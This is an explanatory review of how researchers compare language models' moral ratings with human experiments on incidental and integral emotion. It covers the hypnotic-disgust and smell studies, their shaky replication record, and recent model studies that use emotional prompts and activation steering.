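# Validating language model moral judgment against human effects that may not replicate

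## What does it mean to check a model's moral judgment against people?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. People now routinely ask these programs moral questions. A moral judgment is a rating or verdict on how wrong, acceptable or blameworthy an act is. Evaluators want to know how good the models' judgments are before anyone relies on them for serious decisions. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) describes a *Nature* paper in which the philosopher Joshua May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities give the allocation of organ transplants as an example.

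An evaluator usually asks a model a moral question and compares its answer with people's answers to the same question, which form the human baseline. According to Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, existing evaluations focus primarily on whether models can match human judgments. When a model departs from the baseline, evaluators often call it misaligned, meaning that its behavior does not fit the human values it ought to follow. Whether that label is justified depends on the baseline as much as on the model.

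### Vignettes, ratings and treatments

Most of these tests use vignettes, short written descriptions of an act for someone to judge. One well-known vignette comes from a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt, which May (2014) analyzes in detail in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*. The full vignette describes Dan, a student council representative who schedules discussions at his school and picks topics that appeal to both professors and students.

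The reader then rates the act on a scale. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) used a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable) for both models and people. Someone who finds an act dubious but forgivable might mark a 3 or a 4. The numbers have an order, but nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 3 covers the same moral distance as the step from 5 to 6. Two people who agree about an act may also mark different numbers.

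An experimenter also can't tell from a single rating what produced it. To estimate an effect, the experimenter changes one thing and compares ratings with and without the change. In the simplest design, the experimenter randomly assigns people to two groups that judge the same vignettes, and only one group receives the treatment. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything else (strictness, mood, habits with rating scales), so the difference between their mean ratings estimates the treatment's effect.

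Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized volunteers to feel a pang of disgust when they read a trigger word, either "take" or "often". They wrote two versions of Dan's story, one with each word. On a scale from 0 (not at all morally wrong) to 100 (extremely morally wrong), volunteers whose version contained their trigger word gave Dan a mean rating of 14, and those whose version didn't gave him 2.7. The estimated treatment effect is the difference, 11.3 points.

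An experimenter can also have the same person rate the story with and without the treatment, then take the difference between the two ratings. This needs fewer people, because each serves as their own control, but the raters can see what changed and may guess why. Saim and Jiang used this design with their human raters.

### Whose emotion, and about what?

The hypnotized volunteers felt disgust, but Dan had done nothing to cause it. An emotion that the judge feels for reasons unrelated to the act is called an incidental emotion. The standard example is disgust at a bad smell in the room, which Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan used in the first experiment of *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). The claim that incidental disgust makes moral judgments harsher is called the amplification hypothesis, and psychologists dispute it after several failed replications. Landy and Goodwin explain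 in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015) why so much of the research uses disgust. Anger usually comes with the thought that somebody did something wrong, so an experimenter who induces anger may also induce a moral opinion. Rotting food can disgust a person without anyone having done wrong, so disgust allows a cleaner test of what the feeling does by itself.

Integral emotion is what the judge feels because of the act. In one vignette from *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, someone leaves a dead rat in a neighbor's kitchen, and a reader's disgust is a response to the act being judged. It is hard to tell whether this disgust makes the act seem worse or the reader first judges the act wrong and feels disgusted as a result. Landy and Goodwin call the second possibility the elicitation hypothesis.

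Integral and incidental feelings can occur together. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) describes a person eating ice cream in a sunny park who meets a charity worker with a photograph of a starving child. The pang at the photograph is integral to the decision to give, and the good mood from the weather is incidental. On one leading account, incidental feelings sway a judgment because people mistake them for a reaction to what they are judging. The paper cites experiments in which the effect of mood disappeared once participants noticed where the mood came from.

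The narrator's emotion is one that the text attributes to the person whose act is being judged. It belongs to neither of these types, because the judge need not feel it. Saim and Jiang took a first-person line about buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, and produced a version in which the buyer does so "feeling remorse". A reader of that version may feel nothing, but has learned something about the buyer that could reasonably affect the verdict. A smell in the room carries no information about the puppy or its buyer. So if ratings change after a smell, something irrelevant has probably influenced the judgment, but if they change after a mention of remorse, the judge may only have understood the sentence correctly.

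This matters for language models because evaluators cannot expose them to a smell. To study emotion in a model, they need a substitute, and the easiest is a few words in the vignette.

### How large is an effect, and how sure is it?

Suppose 100 people rate a vignette in a clean room and give it a mean acceptability of 3.8 out of 7. Another 100 rate it in a room that stinks, and their mean is 3.5. In both groups the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around the group's mean, is 1.5. (All these numbers are invented.) The effect size d is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation:

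d = (3.8 − 3.5) / 1.5 = 0.2

The positive sign here means harsher judgment under the smell. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a reader compare a study that used a seven-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale, and *Problems and alternatives of testing significance using null hypothesis and P-value* recommends d for rating scales because their units have no intrinsic meaning. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* advises comparing an effect with others in the literature or translating it into ordinary language, instead of relying on stock labels such as "small" and "large". If the ratings follow bell curves, an effect of 0.2 means that a random person from the smelly room will be harsher than a random person from the clean room about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the smell had no effect.

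The effect size d divides the shift in the mean rating by the standard deviation of the ratings, so a shift of 0.3 points gives d = 1 if the standard deviation is also 0.3. A model that gives nearly the same number every time could therefore show a very large d for a shift that would look trivial among people. Comparisons between the two should also include the shift in raw points.

Two hundred people are a sample, so the estimate has some error. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how much, and for the invented experiment it runs from about −0.08 to 0.48. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes such an interval as the range of effect sizes more compatible with the data than those outside it, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold. Over many valid uses of the method, 95 percent of the intervals will contain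 the true effect. That figure is not the probability that this particular interval contains it, although *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate that certainty. Here the interval contains zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also contains 0.4, twice the estimate. Greenland and colleagues list reading "not significant" as "no effect" among the errors people make.

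A direct replication is a new study that repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, though never exactly. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, imagine repeating a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. The new study could use Obama again or the current president. The right choice depends on which features of the stimulus the original claim was about, and people can get that wrong.

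Publication bias is the tendency for significant results to be published more often than null results. It hides failures and also makes effects look larger than they are. With 100 people in each group, an observed effect must be at least about d = 0.28 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every experiment that finds a significant effect in the right direction overestimates it by 40 percent or more. A reader who sees only those experiments will be misled, even though each was done honestly. In Landy and Goodwin's review of incidental disgust, the average d was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. This looks like publication bias, although the difference was not statistically significant.

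Heterogeneity is real variation in an effect across people, items, populations or laboratories, beyond sampling error. An average d of 0.2 could mean that everybody shifts slightly, or that people respond differently, with one in five shifting by a whole standard deviation and the rest not moving.

### Where the human standard comes from

An evaluator can compare a model with a published human effect. An effect used as the standard in this way is a reference finding, and it requires no new data collection. Alternatively, the evaluator can recruit new raters and give them the same items as the model. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* compared models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas, and Saim and Jiang recruited four annotators.

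A reference finding can be wrong because the effect is absent or much smaller than reported. Tyner and colleagues attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioral sciences, mostly with samples large enough to detect the original effect almost every time. About 49 percent of the papers replicated by the usual criterion, a significant result in the original direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some of the failures may be due to problems with the replications. Even so, an evaluator who picks a published effect without checking later research on it has a roughly even chance of picking one that doesn't replicate.

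Descriptions of the finding can also distort it. The shift in Dan's ratings was statistically significant, but the mean was 14 out of 100, which, as May points out, is near the "not at all morally wrong" end of the scale. Wheatley and Haidt nevertheless wrote that disgusted participants "condemned Dan". Several philosophers repeated this, and one wrote that the hypnotized subjects judged Dan's actions morally wrong. An evaluator who relied on these descriptions would expect a humanlike model to condemn Dan and would fault a model that didn't, even though the participants hadn't either.

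Fresh samples avoid both problems but have others. The raters may be too few, unlike the people whose values matter, or bored. A newer concern is whether they are answering for themselves. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 participants and looked for signs, such as pasted text, that a language model had helped with the written answers. They found such signs in under 10 percent of participants on Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, and in over 80 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They could not independently confirm who had used a model, and their count includes people who only wanted their grammar fixed.

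Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring study, led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific. Gordon's team flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies as probably not written by a human, and about 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which outside researchers cannot inspect. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Gordon was looking for surveys that no human had filled in, while Xu and Malkin were looking for humans who had help. Both results suggest that Mechanical Turk is a poor source for a human baseline. When that baseline is used to check a language model, the contamination is worse than ordinary noise, since people who consult chatbots will tend to agree with them.

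A reader can judge a human baseline only if the evaluator describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, has developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any differences between the human test and the model's. The same details are relevant to human baselines for moral judgment.

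### From a difference to a verdict

Saim and Jiang found that most of their models' ratings rose when the narrator's emotion was positive and fell when it was negative, while their four annotators showed no such systematic pattern. They concluded that there is "an alignment gap in current LLMs". This inference has four steps, each of which rests on an assumption.

1. *People do X.* This assumes that the human result is real, is about as large as stated, and holds for the people with whom the model ought to be compared. A false reference finding breaks the inference at this point, and so does a sample too small to reveal what people in general do.

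2. *The model does Y.* This assumes that the model's answers reflect a stable tendency and would survive a change in the wording of the question. Saim and Jiang themselves cite earlier work by Nino Scherrer and colleagues, who found that models' moral answers are highly sensitive to how a scenario is framed.

3. *X and Y differ.* This assumes that people and model faced the same task, and that the gap is larger than the uncertainty on both sides. A significant shift in the model next to a non-significant one in people does not establish a gap, because the interval around the human estimate may be wide enough to include the model's shift.

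4. *Therefore the model is misaligned.* This assumes that the human response is the one the model ought to give, and no quantity of human data can show that. If a foul smell really did make people harsher toward Dan, a model that stayed at 2.7 would be unlike people and none the worse for it. The researchers behind *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* treat certain human tendencies as biases to begin with, and on that view a model that matched people exactly would still be biased.

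## What happens when emotion is added to the moral questions put to language models?

Saim and Jiang wrote emotions into vignettes about thousands of everyday situations. Other researchers have told models to act angry or disgusted, altered their internal activations, or asked them how they feel about an unfair act before letting them punish it. Most of these interventions change the models' answers. Researchers disagree about whether the changes resemble those seen in people, largely because they compare the models with different human results.

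### A feeling in the vignette

Saim and Jiang took their situations from Social-Chem-101, a dataset about the social norms of everyday life. They used the part that comes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum whose users describe something they did and ask strangers to judge it. The dataset includes an estimate, from 0 to 4, of how widely people agree about each act. Saim and Jiang based their main analysis on the 4,678 situations that scored below 3, because they expected emotion to matter most where people already disagree.

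The study used six positive emotions (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride and relief) and six negative ones (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse and sadness). For each situation, OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 picked one positive and one negative emotion and inserted each with one of four sentence templates. In one situation, a parent completely cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet. The positive version begins "Feeling relief" and the negative version "Feeling sadness". The other templates begin with "Out of" or "In my" followed by the emotion, or use an adverb such as "angrily". GPT-5.1 was told not to explain the feeling, so the reader learns that the parent felt relief but not why. It was also told to pick emotions that would create a strong moral contrast and still be plausible for the narrator, so its choices depended on the act being described.

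Seven models, including GPT-5.1, rated the original and both altered versions on a scale from 1 to 7. The shift is the rating with the emotion minus the rating without it, so a positive shift means the model rated the act more acceptable when the emotion was added. The table below shows the mean shifts. "8B" in a model's name means it has eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

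| Who rated | Positive emotion added | Negative emotion added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four human annotators (100 situations) | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Positive emotion raised the mean rating in six of the seven models, and negative emotion lowered it in five. Only four models showed both effects, but all seven do when Saim and Jiang exclude remorse and relief, some only barely. The pattern also appeared in situations where most people agree about the norm. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings shifted more in these situations (+1.18 with positive emotion and −0.87 with negative) than in contested ones, which counts against the idea that emotion only changes ratings in borderline cases. On a second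 dataset, about what people deserve, adding emotion sometimes led models to rate unreasonable claims above reasonable ones.

Saim and Jiang conclude that less capable models are more susceptible. The means support this, since Qwen-3-8B shifted most and the two proprietary models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, shifted least. But large shifts in opposite directions can average to nearly zero. With negative emotion, the shifts of Qwen-3-30B had a mean of only +0.15 but a standard deviation of 1.75. The root-mean-square shift, which counts rises and falls alike, was about 2.0 points for Qwen-3-8B, 1.8 for Qwen-3-30B and 0.8 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was therefore steadier than both Qwen models, while Qwen-3-30B shifted nearly as much as Qwen-3-8B but less consistently in one direction. Qwen-3-30B is also an awkward test of the effect of size, because it uses only about three billion of its parameters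 for any one word. Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's steadiness is a strength or a failure to take relevant emotion into account.

Four annotators then rated all three versions of 100 of the situations, chosen at random. Their mean rating rose by 0.20 points with positive emotion and by 0.25 with negative emotion. Saim and Jiang suggest that people read a negative emotion as information about the circumstances, which may partly excuse the act. They call the contrast with the models' ratings an alignment gap.

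The size of the gap varies greatly by model. With negative emotion, Qwen-3-8B differs from the annotators by 1.40 points and GPT-5.1 by 0.49. With positive emotion, GPT-5.1 differs by only 0.08. On average, the judgments of Qwen-3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B moved in the same directions as the annotators'. How the question is asked may matter too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) took dilemmas from the same forum, kept the moral conflict fixed, and varied the instructions and the form of the answer. These changes affected which verdict a model reached and often whether it blamed the narrator.

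### Telling a model to feel, and steering it

In Saim and Jiang's vignettes, the person who acted has the emotion. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tried to induce emotion in the model itself. They tested whether an emotion shifted the model's responses in the same direction as in published human experiments, mostly on incidental emotion. Their tests cover gambling, bargaining and charity as well as moral and legal judgment.

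The researchers induced emotion in two ways. The simpler way was an emotional prompt, an instruction to the model to pretend to feel an emotion such as anger, usually with a few examples of angry text. They used words such as "mildly" or "highly" to set the strength of the emotion.

The other is activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, the activations. Tak and colleagues fed a model emotional and neutral texts and used a simple classifier to find the direction in which the activations for, say, angry text differ from those for neutral text. That direction is the steering vector v. While the model is answering a question, they replace the activations h at a chosen layer with

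h′ = h + β · v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ keeps only its direction, and β sets the strength of the steering. In Qwen3-4B, the small model the study focuses on, steering worked best at layers 25 and 26 with β between 20 and 40. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, and the prompt doesn't have to mention emotion.

Prompting and steering have different effects on the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. When prompted to act afraid, the model wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be a frightened human, then considered what such a person would choose. Under strong steering toward fear, it wrote "I'm shaking" and kept returning to what the question was. It chose the $100 in both cases. Tak and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning "thinking about emotion" and the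 second "emotional thinking".

Prompts had larger effects than steering, and some were implausibly large. After even a mild fear prompt, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Steering also made it more cautious, but it still responded to the payoff. Tak and colleagues therefore warn that a bigger shift in the human direction isn't necessarily more human-like.

The test of moral condemnation uses vignettes about harm, unfairness and impurity, including the six core vignettes from the hypnosis experiment that produced the story of Dan. In one, a man cooks and eats his dog after a car kills it. The model rates its agreement, on a five-point scale, that the act is wrong and that it deserves punishment. The condemnation score is the average of these two ratings. Separate questions ask about harm, consequences and whether the model would do the same. Each question appears twice, with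 the answer options in opposite orders, in case the model tends to pick the first option.

Disgust raised Qwen3's condemnation under both methods. The model still condemned vignettes more when it rated them as more harmful, so its judgments also depended on the content of the story. Tak and colleagues found higher condemnation under disgust in the other model families too.

The legal task uses stories of negligence and wrongdoing, such as drunk driving, a data breach, or a salesman who sells a car with a defect he knows about. The model rates whether the person should be blamed and whether the punishment should be severe. The human standard is a 1998 experiment by Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock, in which angry participants blamed and punished more. Qwen3 recommended more severe punishment when steered toward anger, which Tak and colleagues count as consistent with the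 human pattern. The result was less stable in other models. In some of them, the effect of anger shrank, vanished or reversed when Tak and colleagues switched off the written reasoning.

The anger vector may also mix personal anger with moral outrage or compassion, as Tak and colleagues suspect. In human experiments angry people gave less to welfare recipients, but several of the steered models gave more. If the vector is mixed, steering toward "anger" might raise punishment partly by introducing the thought that somebody has done wrong. This problem led psychologists to prefer disgust in experiments on people.

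Tak and colleagues acknowledge that "the magnitude and reliability of some effects remain debated", citing Landy and Goodwin's review beside the original hypnosis study. They still use the reported human effects as benchmarks and score a model as human-aligned when its judgments shift in the same direction.

Outside researchers can steer only models whose weights are public, which is one reason to work with small ones. Anthropic has studied the internals of one of its own larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has internal representations of emotion concepts. According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back in, and recorded the activation pattern typical of each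 emotion. These patterns affect the model's behavior, whether or not anything in the model resembles a feeling. The work makes it plausible that steering could alter moral ratings in a large model too, but does not show that it does. Other recent work on induced emotion, such as *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), concerns series of decisions in which a model learns as it goes, rather than moral verdicts.

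### The same direction, opposite verdicts

Saim and Jiang tested models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, as did Tak and colleagues, and in both studies negative emotion made a small Qwen3 model harsher. Saim and Jiang treat this as a departure from human judgment, while Tak and colleagues treat it as agreement.

Both sets of data can be right, because the treatments differ. A person might judge more harshly when disgusted and still not mind that a puppy buyer felt disgust. But Saim and Jiang don't separate the two cases in their theory. They motivate the study with the theory that people use their own feelings as a clue to what they are judging. They then measure congruence, which is how often each model's ratings move as the theory predicts, rising with positive emotion and falling with negative emotion. Qwen-3-8B scored highest, with 79 percent of situations fully congruent, and GPT-5.1 scored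 lowest. Yet Qwen-3-8B was also the furthest from the four annotators. If Saim and Jiang had used the theory as their only human standard, they could have reported Qwen-3-8B as the most human-like of the seven models.

A model whose ratings never changed when emotion was added would differ from Saim and Jiang's annotators by 0.20 points for positive emotion and 0.25 for negative, which is closer overall than any of the seven real models came. By the standard of Tak and colleagues, however, it would show none of the human effects of disgust and anger. Two evaluators using these different standards would therefore reach opposite conclusions about how well the same model matches people.

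The disagreement is therefore about how people make moral judgments. If incidental disgust has little effect on human moral judgment, Qwen3's harsher ratings under disgust match a published claim that is wrong about humans. If the four annotators are unusual, the gap Saim and Jiang report could shrink or grow with four different annotators.

Tak and colleagues also don't assume that a human-like shift is good. Emotional biases may be desirable in models meant to simulate people, they write, but the same susceptibility is a safety concern in models meant to give consistent decisions. For the second purpose, their advice would be close to that of Saim and Jiang, who call the shifts a vulnerability. The word "aligned" obscures this distinction, because in *Sparks of Rationality* it often means only that the model moved in the same direction as people reportedly do.

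### Comparisons with larger human samples

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) removes one of these uncertainties by using a larger human sample. It compared four models with 1,159 adults in a fairness game. One player divides 30 points with another, who has no say, and keeps between 15 and 20 of them. An observer has 10 points and can give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Before choosing, the observer rates how pleasant or unpleasant they feel and how aroused they are, on scales from −100 to 100. The emotion is integral, because the unfair division causes it.

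The main study had 1,017 people and 4,068 "agents". Liu and colleagues produced the agents by running each of the four models 1,017 times, each time with a description of one participant's age, gender and psychological traits. Because all the agents come from four models, their large number is little evidence of how language models in general behave.

People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as the price of punishing rose. The models switched to punishing almost as soon as the division moved away from 15–15, and the price affected them less. Among unfair divisions, the correlation between pleasant feeling and punishment was −0.19 in people, so those who felt worse punished somewhat more. It was −0.73 in OpenAI's o3-mini and −0.62 in DeepSeek-R1, but only −0.10 in the older GPT-3.5.

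A correlation doesn't show that the reported emotion affects the choice, so Liu and colleagues also ran the game without the emotion questions. Both people and models punished more when they had to report their emotions, and in three of the four models the increase was larger than in people. To check that the reporting task itself wasn't responsible, they had some people solve a small arithmetic problem on the same grid. People who reported emotions punished more than those who did arithmetic (d = 0.19).

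This part of the study had 142 people, far fewer than the headline figure. The statistics for the arithmetic comparison imply about 1,420 observations, ten per person. If the test treated those as independent, it overstated how certain the result is. The question about emotion may also affect a model differently than a person. Once a model has reported −80, that number is part of the text from which it produces its decision, and forgiveness may be an unlikely continuation of that text. Liu and colleagues infer that something like an intermediate emotional state guides the choice, but the experiment doesn't rule out this simpler explanation.

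Liu and colleagues report both a similarity and a deficit when comparing the models with people. Emotion and punishment go together in both, but the models weigh emotion too heavily and cost too lightly. They could detect this excess only because they measured how strongly people respond, as well as the direction of the effect.

Newer models no longer generally punish more than people do. In *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (2024), Lei, Liu and colleagues used the same game and apparently the same 1,017 people. The paper's August 2026 version covers ten models. People punished in 35 percent of rounds, compared with 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 33 percent for GPT-5, 20 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Lei and colleagues describe a trend in which moderately capable models punish rigidly and the most capable ones show human-like restraint. Ten models are few for establishing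 such a trend, and some fit it badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored far below GPT-5 on their test of general ability, yet its punishment rate of 36 percent was closer to the human rate. Gemini 3 Pro now differs from people as clearly as some of the harsh models did, but it punishes less than people do.

A model can also match people's punishment rate without matching their use of emotion. Lei and colleagues measured how varied the reported emotions were, using a statistic that is zero when every report is the same. People scored 1.08 and GPT-5 scored 0.20, the lowest of the ten models, although its punishment rate was among the closest to the human rate.

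*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reports the broadest comparison of models. It covers 22 models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and uses dilemmas with two options, one of which breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a criminal gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The 138 emotional versions add a vivid description of the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. The emotion is again integral, since it bears on the decision, as a bad smell does not. Sauter and Schirmer gave each model every version 60 times, varying the wording and order of options. The emotional shift is the proportion of times a model chose to break the rule in the emotional version minus the proportion in the plain version.

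For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, each seeing only one version of any dilemma. Adding vivid suffering made them choose the rule-breaking option more often, by 10.5 percentage points on average. Most of the models' shifts, across this and two other kinds of added context, were between 5 and 15 points. On average, then, people and models seem to shift by similar amounts, and they shift in the same direction.

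Models resemble people less closely on individual dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer tested whether emotion shifted a model's judgments most on the same dilemmas where it shifted people's most. The rank correlation was 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −0.12 for Llama-3.1-70B, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A model can therefore match the average human shift while shifting on different dilemmas than people do.

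Still, the human data are too thin to show how often that happens. A sample of 132 is enough to show that vivid suffering moves people in general, but not which dilemmas it moves them on. Each dilemma had four versions, so each version got about 33 answers. If people split roughly evenly between the options, the standard error of the human shift on a single dilemma is about 12 percentage points, which is larger than the average shift. Even a model that matched people perfectly would correlate poorly with estimates this noisy.

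Sauter and Schirmer also used activation steering to weaken or strengthen Llama-3.1-8B's responses to the added suffering. The steering lowered the model's scores on standard tests of ability by one to three percentage points. They leave open how strong the response should be.

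## What did the original experiments on people report?

The human standard for disgust in *Sparks of Rationality* goes back to the hypnosis experiments in which volunteers judged Dan and his discussion topics. A handful of such experiments, most of them about disgust, were published between 1998 and 2011 and put incidental emotion into textbooks as an influence on moral judgment. Their results are less consistent than the usual summaries suggest, and several of the effects appeared only in some people or for some vignettes.

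### Hypnosis

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, wanted to change what people felt about an act without changing any fact about it. They screened psychology classes for students who respond strongly to hypnosis and recruited 64 for a first experiment. They hypnotized the students, told them to feel disgust at a trigger word, and told them to forget the suggestion. The students then rated six vignettes about wrongdoing, three with the trigger word and three without. The vignettes described sex between second cousins, eating one's dead dog, taking bribes, ambulance chasing, shoplifting and stealing library books.

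Wheatley and Haidt analyzed only the 45 students who had forgotten the suggestion, because the others knew where their disgust came from. The mean wrongness rating was 73.9 out of 100 with the trigger word and 64.7 without it. As a rough check that the hypnosis had worked, assistants offered everyone cookies while repeating the word "take". Students with that trigger word took about half as many cookies as the rest.

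The effect varied widely between vignettes. The rating rose by 24 points for the cousins and by 13 for bribery, but none of the other four changes was statistically significant. The rating for the dog story, which Tak and colleagues later gave to language models, was almost the same with the trigger word (65.3) as without it (65.6). Students already found the story very disgusting without the hypnotic suggestion, so Wheatley and Haidt replaced it with one about littering in their second experiment.

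Wheatley and Haidt recruited 94 people for that experiment and analyzed data from 63. The difference shrank to 3.8 points (73.4 against 69.6). It was not significant on the usual test (p = 0.09) but was significant on a test less sensitive to extreme ratings. None of the six transgressions showed a significant change by itself, and participants judged the library thief slightly less harshly when disgusted. Disgust didn't seem to simply lower every rating, which Wheatley and Haidt checked by also asking about side topics, such as whether participants approved of indoor shopping malls.

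The researchers had added Dan's story as a limiting case and predicted that people would override their disgust, since Dan does nothing wrong. Instead, his rating rose more than the rating for any of the transgressions.

### A smell, a desk, a memory and a film

In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, Schnall and colleagues caused disgust in four ways without hypnosis. In the first, they sprayed "fart spray" lightly or heavily near some participants and asked all participants to judge four acts, including sex between first cousins and releasing a documentary against the wishes of people who appear in it. Lower ratings on the seven-point scale were harsher. According to May, the mean was 3.75 without the smell, 3.15 with a mild smell and 3.18 with a strong one, so the stronger smell had no additional effect. The mild smell significantly changed judgments of marriage and sex between cousins,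 while the strong smell did so only for the documentary.

The other three experiments used a filthy desk, a written memory of something disgusting, and a toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*. In these, the effect appeared only among people who scored high on Private Body Consciousness, a questionnaire about noticing one's own bodily sensations, with items such as "I know immediately when my mouth or throat gets dry". The film experiment also tested sadness, which had a different effect from disgust. This suggests that feeling bad in general isn't enough to produce the effect seen with disgust.

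Landy and Goodwin later converted the results of the disgust experiments to a common scale. The table gives their figure for the full sample of each experiment, including the bitter-drink experiment described below.

| Experiment | Source of disgust | People analyzed | d | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and Haidt, 1 | Trigger word | 45 | 0.53 | Average; two of six vignettes |
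| Wheatley and Haidt, 2 | Trigger word | 63 | 0.25 | Average, on one of two tests; Dan's story |
| Schnall and colleagues, 1 | Smell | 120 | 0.75 | Average; one or two of four vignettes, depending on the dose |
| Schnall and colleagues, 2 | Dirty desk | 43 | 0.13 | People high in body consciousness |
| Schnall and colleagues, 3 | Memory | 69 | 0.04 | People high in body consciousness |
| Schnall and colleagues, 4 | Film | 133 | 0.27 | People high in body consciousness |
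| Eskine and colleagues | Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 | Average; clearest in conservatives |

The memory experiment shows why the last column matters. Its effect across the whole sample was close to zero, so if disgust made the body-conscious participants harsher, the others must have become slightly more lenient on average. An evaluator who concluded from this experiment that disgust makes people harsher would be right only about the body-conscious participants.

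Schnall and colleagues also mention a pilot study in which people who plunged an arm into something gooey judged no more harshly than anyone else. They suggest that the goo was too obvious a source of disgust, so people discounted the feeling.

### A bitter drink, a comedy clip and an angry film

Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, in *A bad taste in the mouth* (2011), gave people a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water before they judged moral transgressions. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues describe this experiment in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, which also reports their attempt to repeat it. The original experiment had 57 participants, three of whom were dropped because they guessed the hypothesis. Of the rest, 15 drank a bitter herbal liquid, 18 drank fruit punch and 21 drank water. They rated the six vignettes from the first hypnosis experiment.

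The effect was very large for this literature, with d = 1.09 for the bitter drink against water. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random person from the bitter group would judge more harshly than a random water drinker about 78 percent of the time. Eskine and colleagues also reported that the effect was stronger in political conservatives. Among the 19 conservatives, d was 2.21, and among about two dozen liberals, it was 0.74 and not significant. Ghelfi and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the two effects differ significantly.

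Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2006) showed people either a comedy clip or a neutral documentary, then gave them two dilemmas about a runaway trolley heading toward five people. In one, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In the other, a switch diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one person. People who had watched the comedy were more likely to approve of pushing the man. The clip made no detectable difference to answers about the switch.

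Tak and colleagues took their standard for anger from a 1998 experiment by Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock, in which participants watched a film clip that made them angry and then judged unrelated cases of negligence. Even in the original experiment, anger affected the punishments they chose less when they expected to have to justify their judgments to someone.

### Three claims about disgust

People often cite the disgust experiments together as proof that disgust "influences" moral judgment. In *On disgust and moral judgment*, Pizarro, Inbar and Helion (2010) distinguish three things this could mean. Disgust could result from judging an act wrong (the elicitation hypothesis), make a wrong act seem worse (the amplification hypothesis), or make people condemn acts they would otherwise consider neutral (which Landy and Goodwin call the moralization hypothesis).

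None of the experiments above tests elicitation, because in all of them the disgust came from something other than the act. Landy and Goodwin describe a study that does provide evidence for it. People who had just read about a moral violation were more likely to complete the fragment REVOL_ING as "revolting" than as "revolving", and more likely to choose a cleaning product when offered a gift. People often say "disgusted" when they mean something closer to "angry", however, which complicates the evidence.

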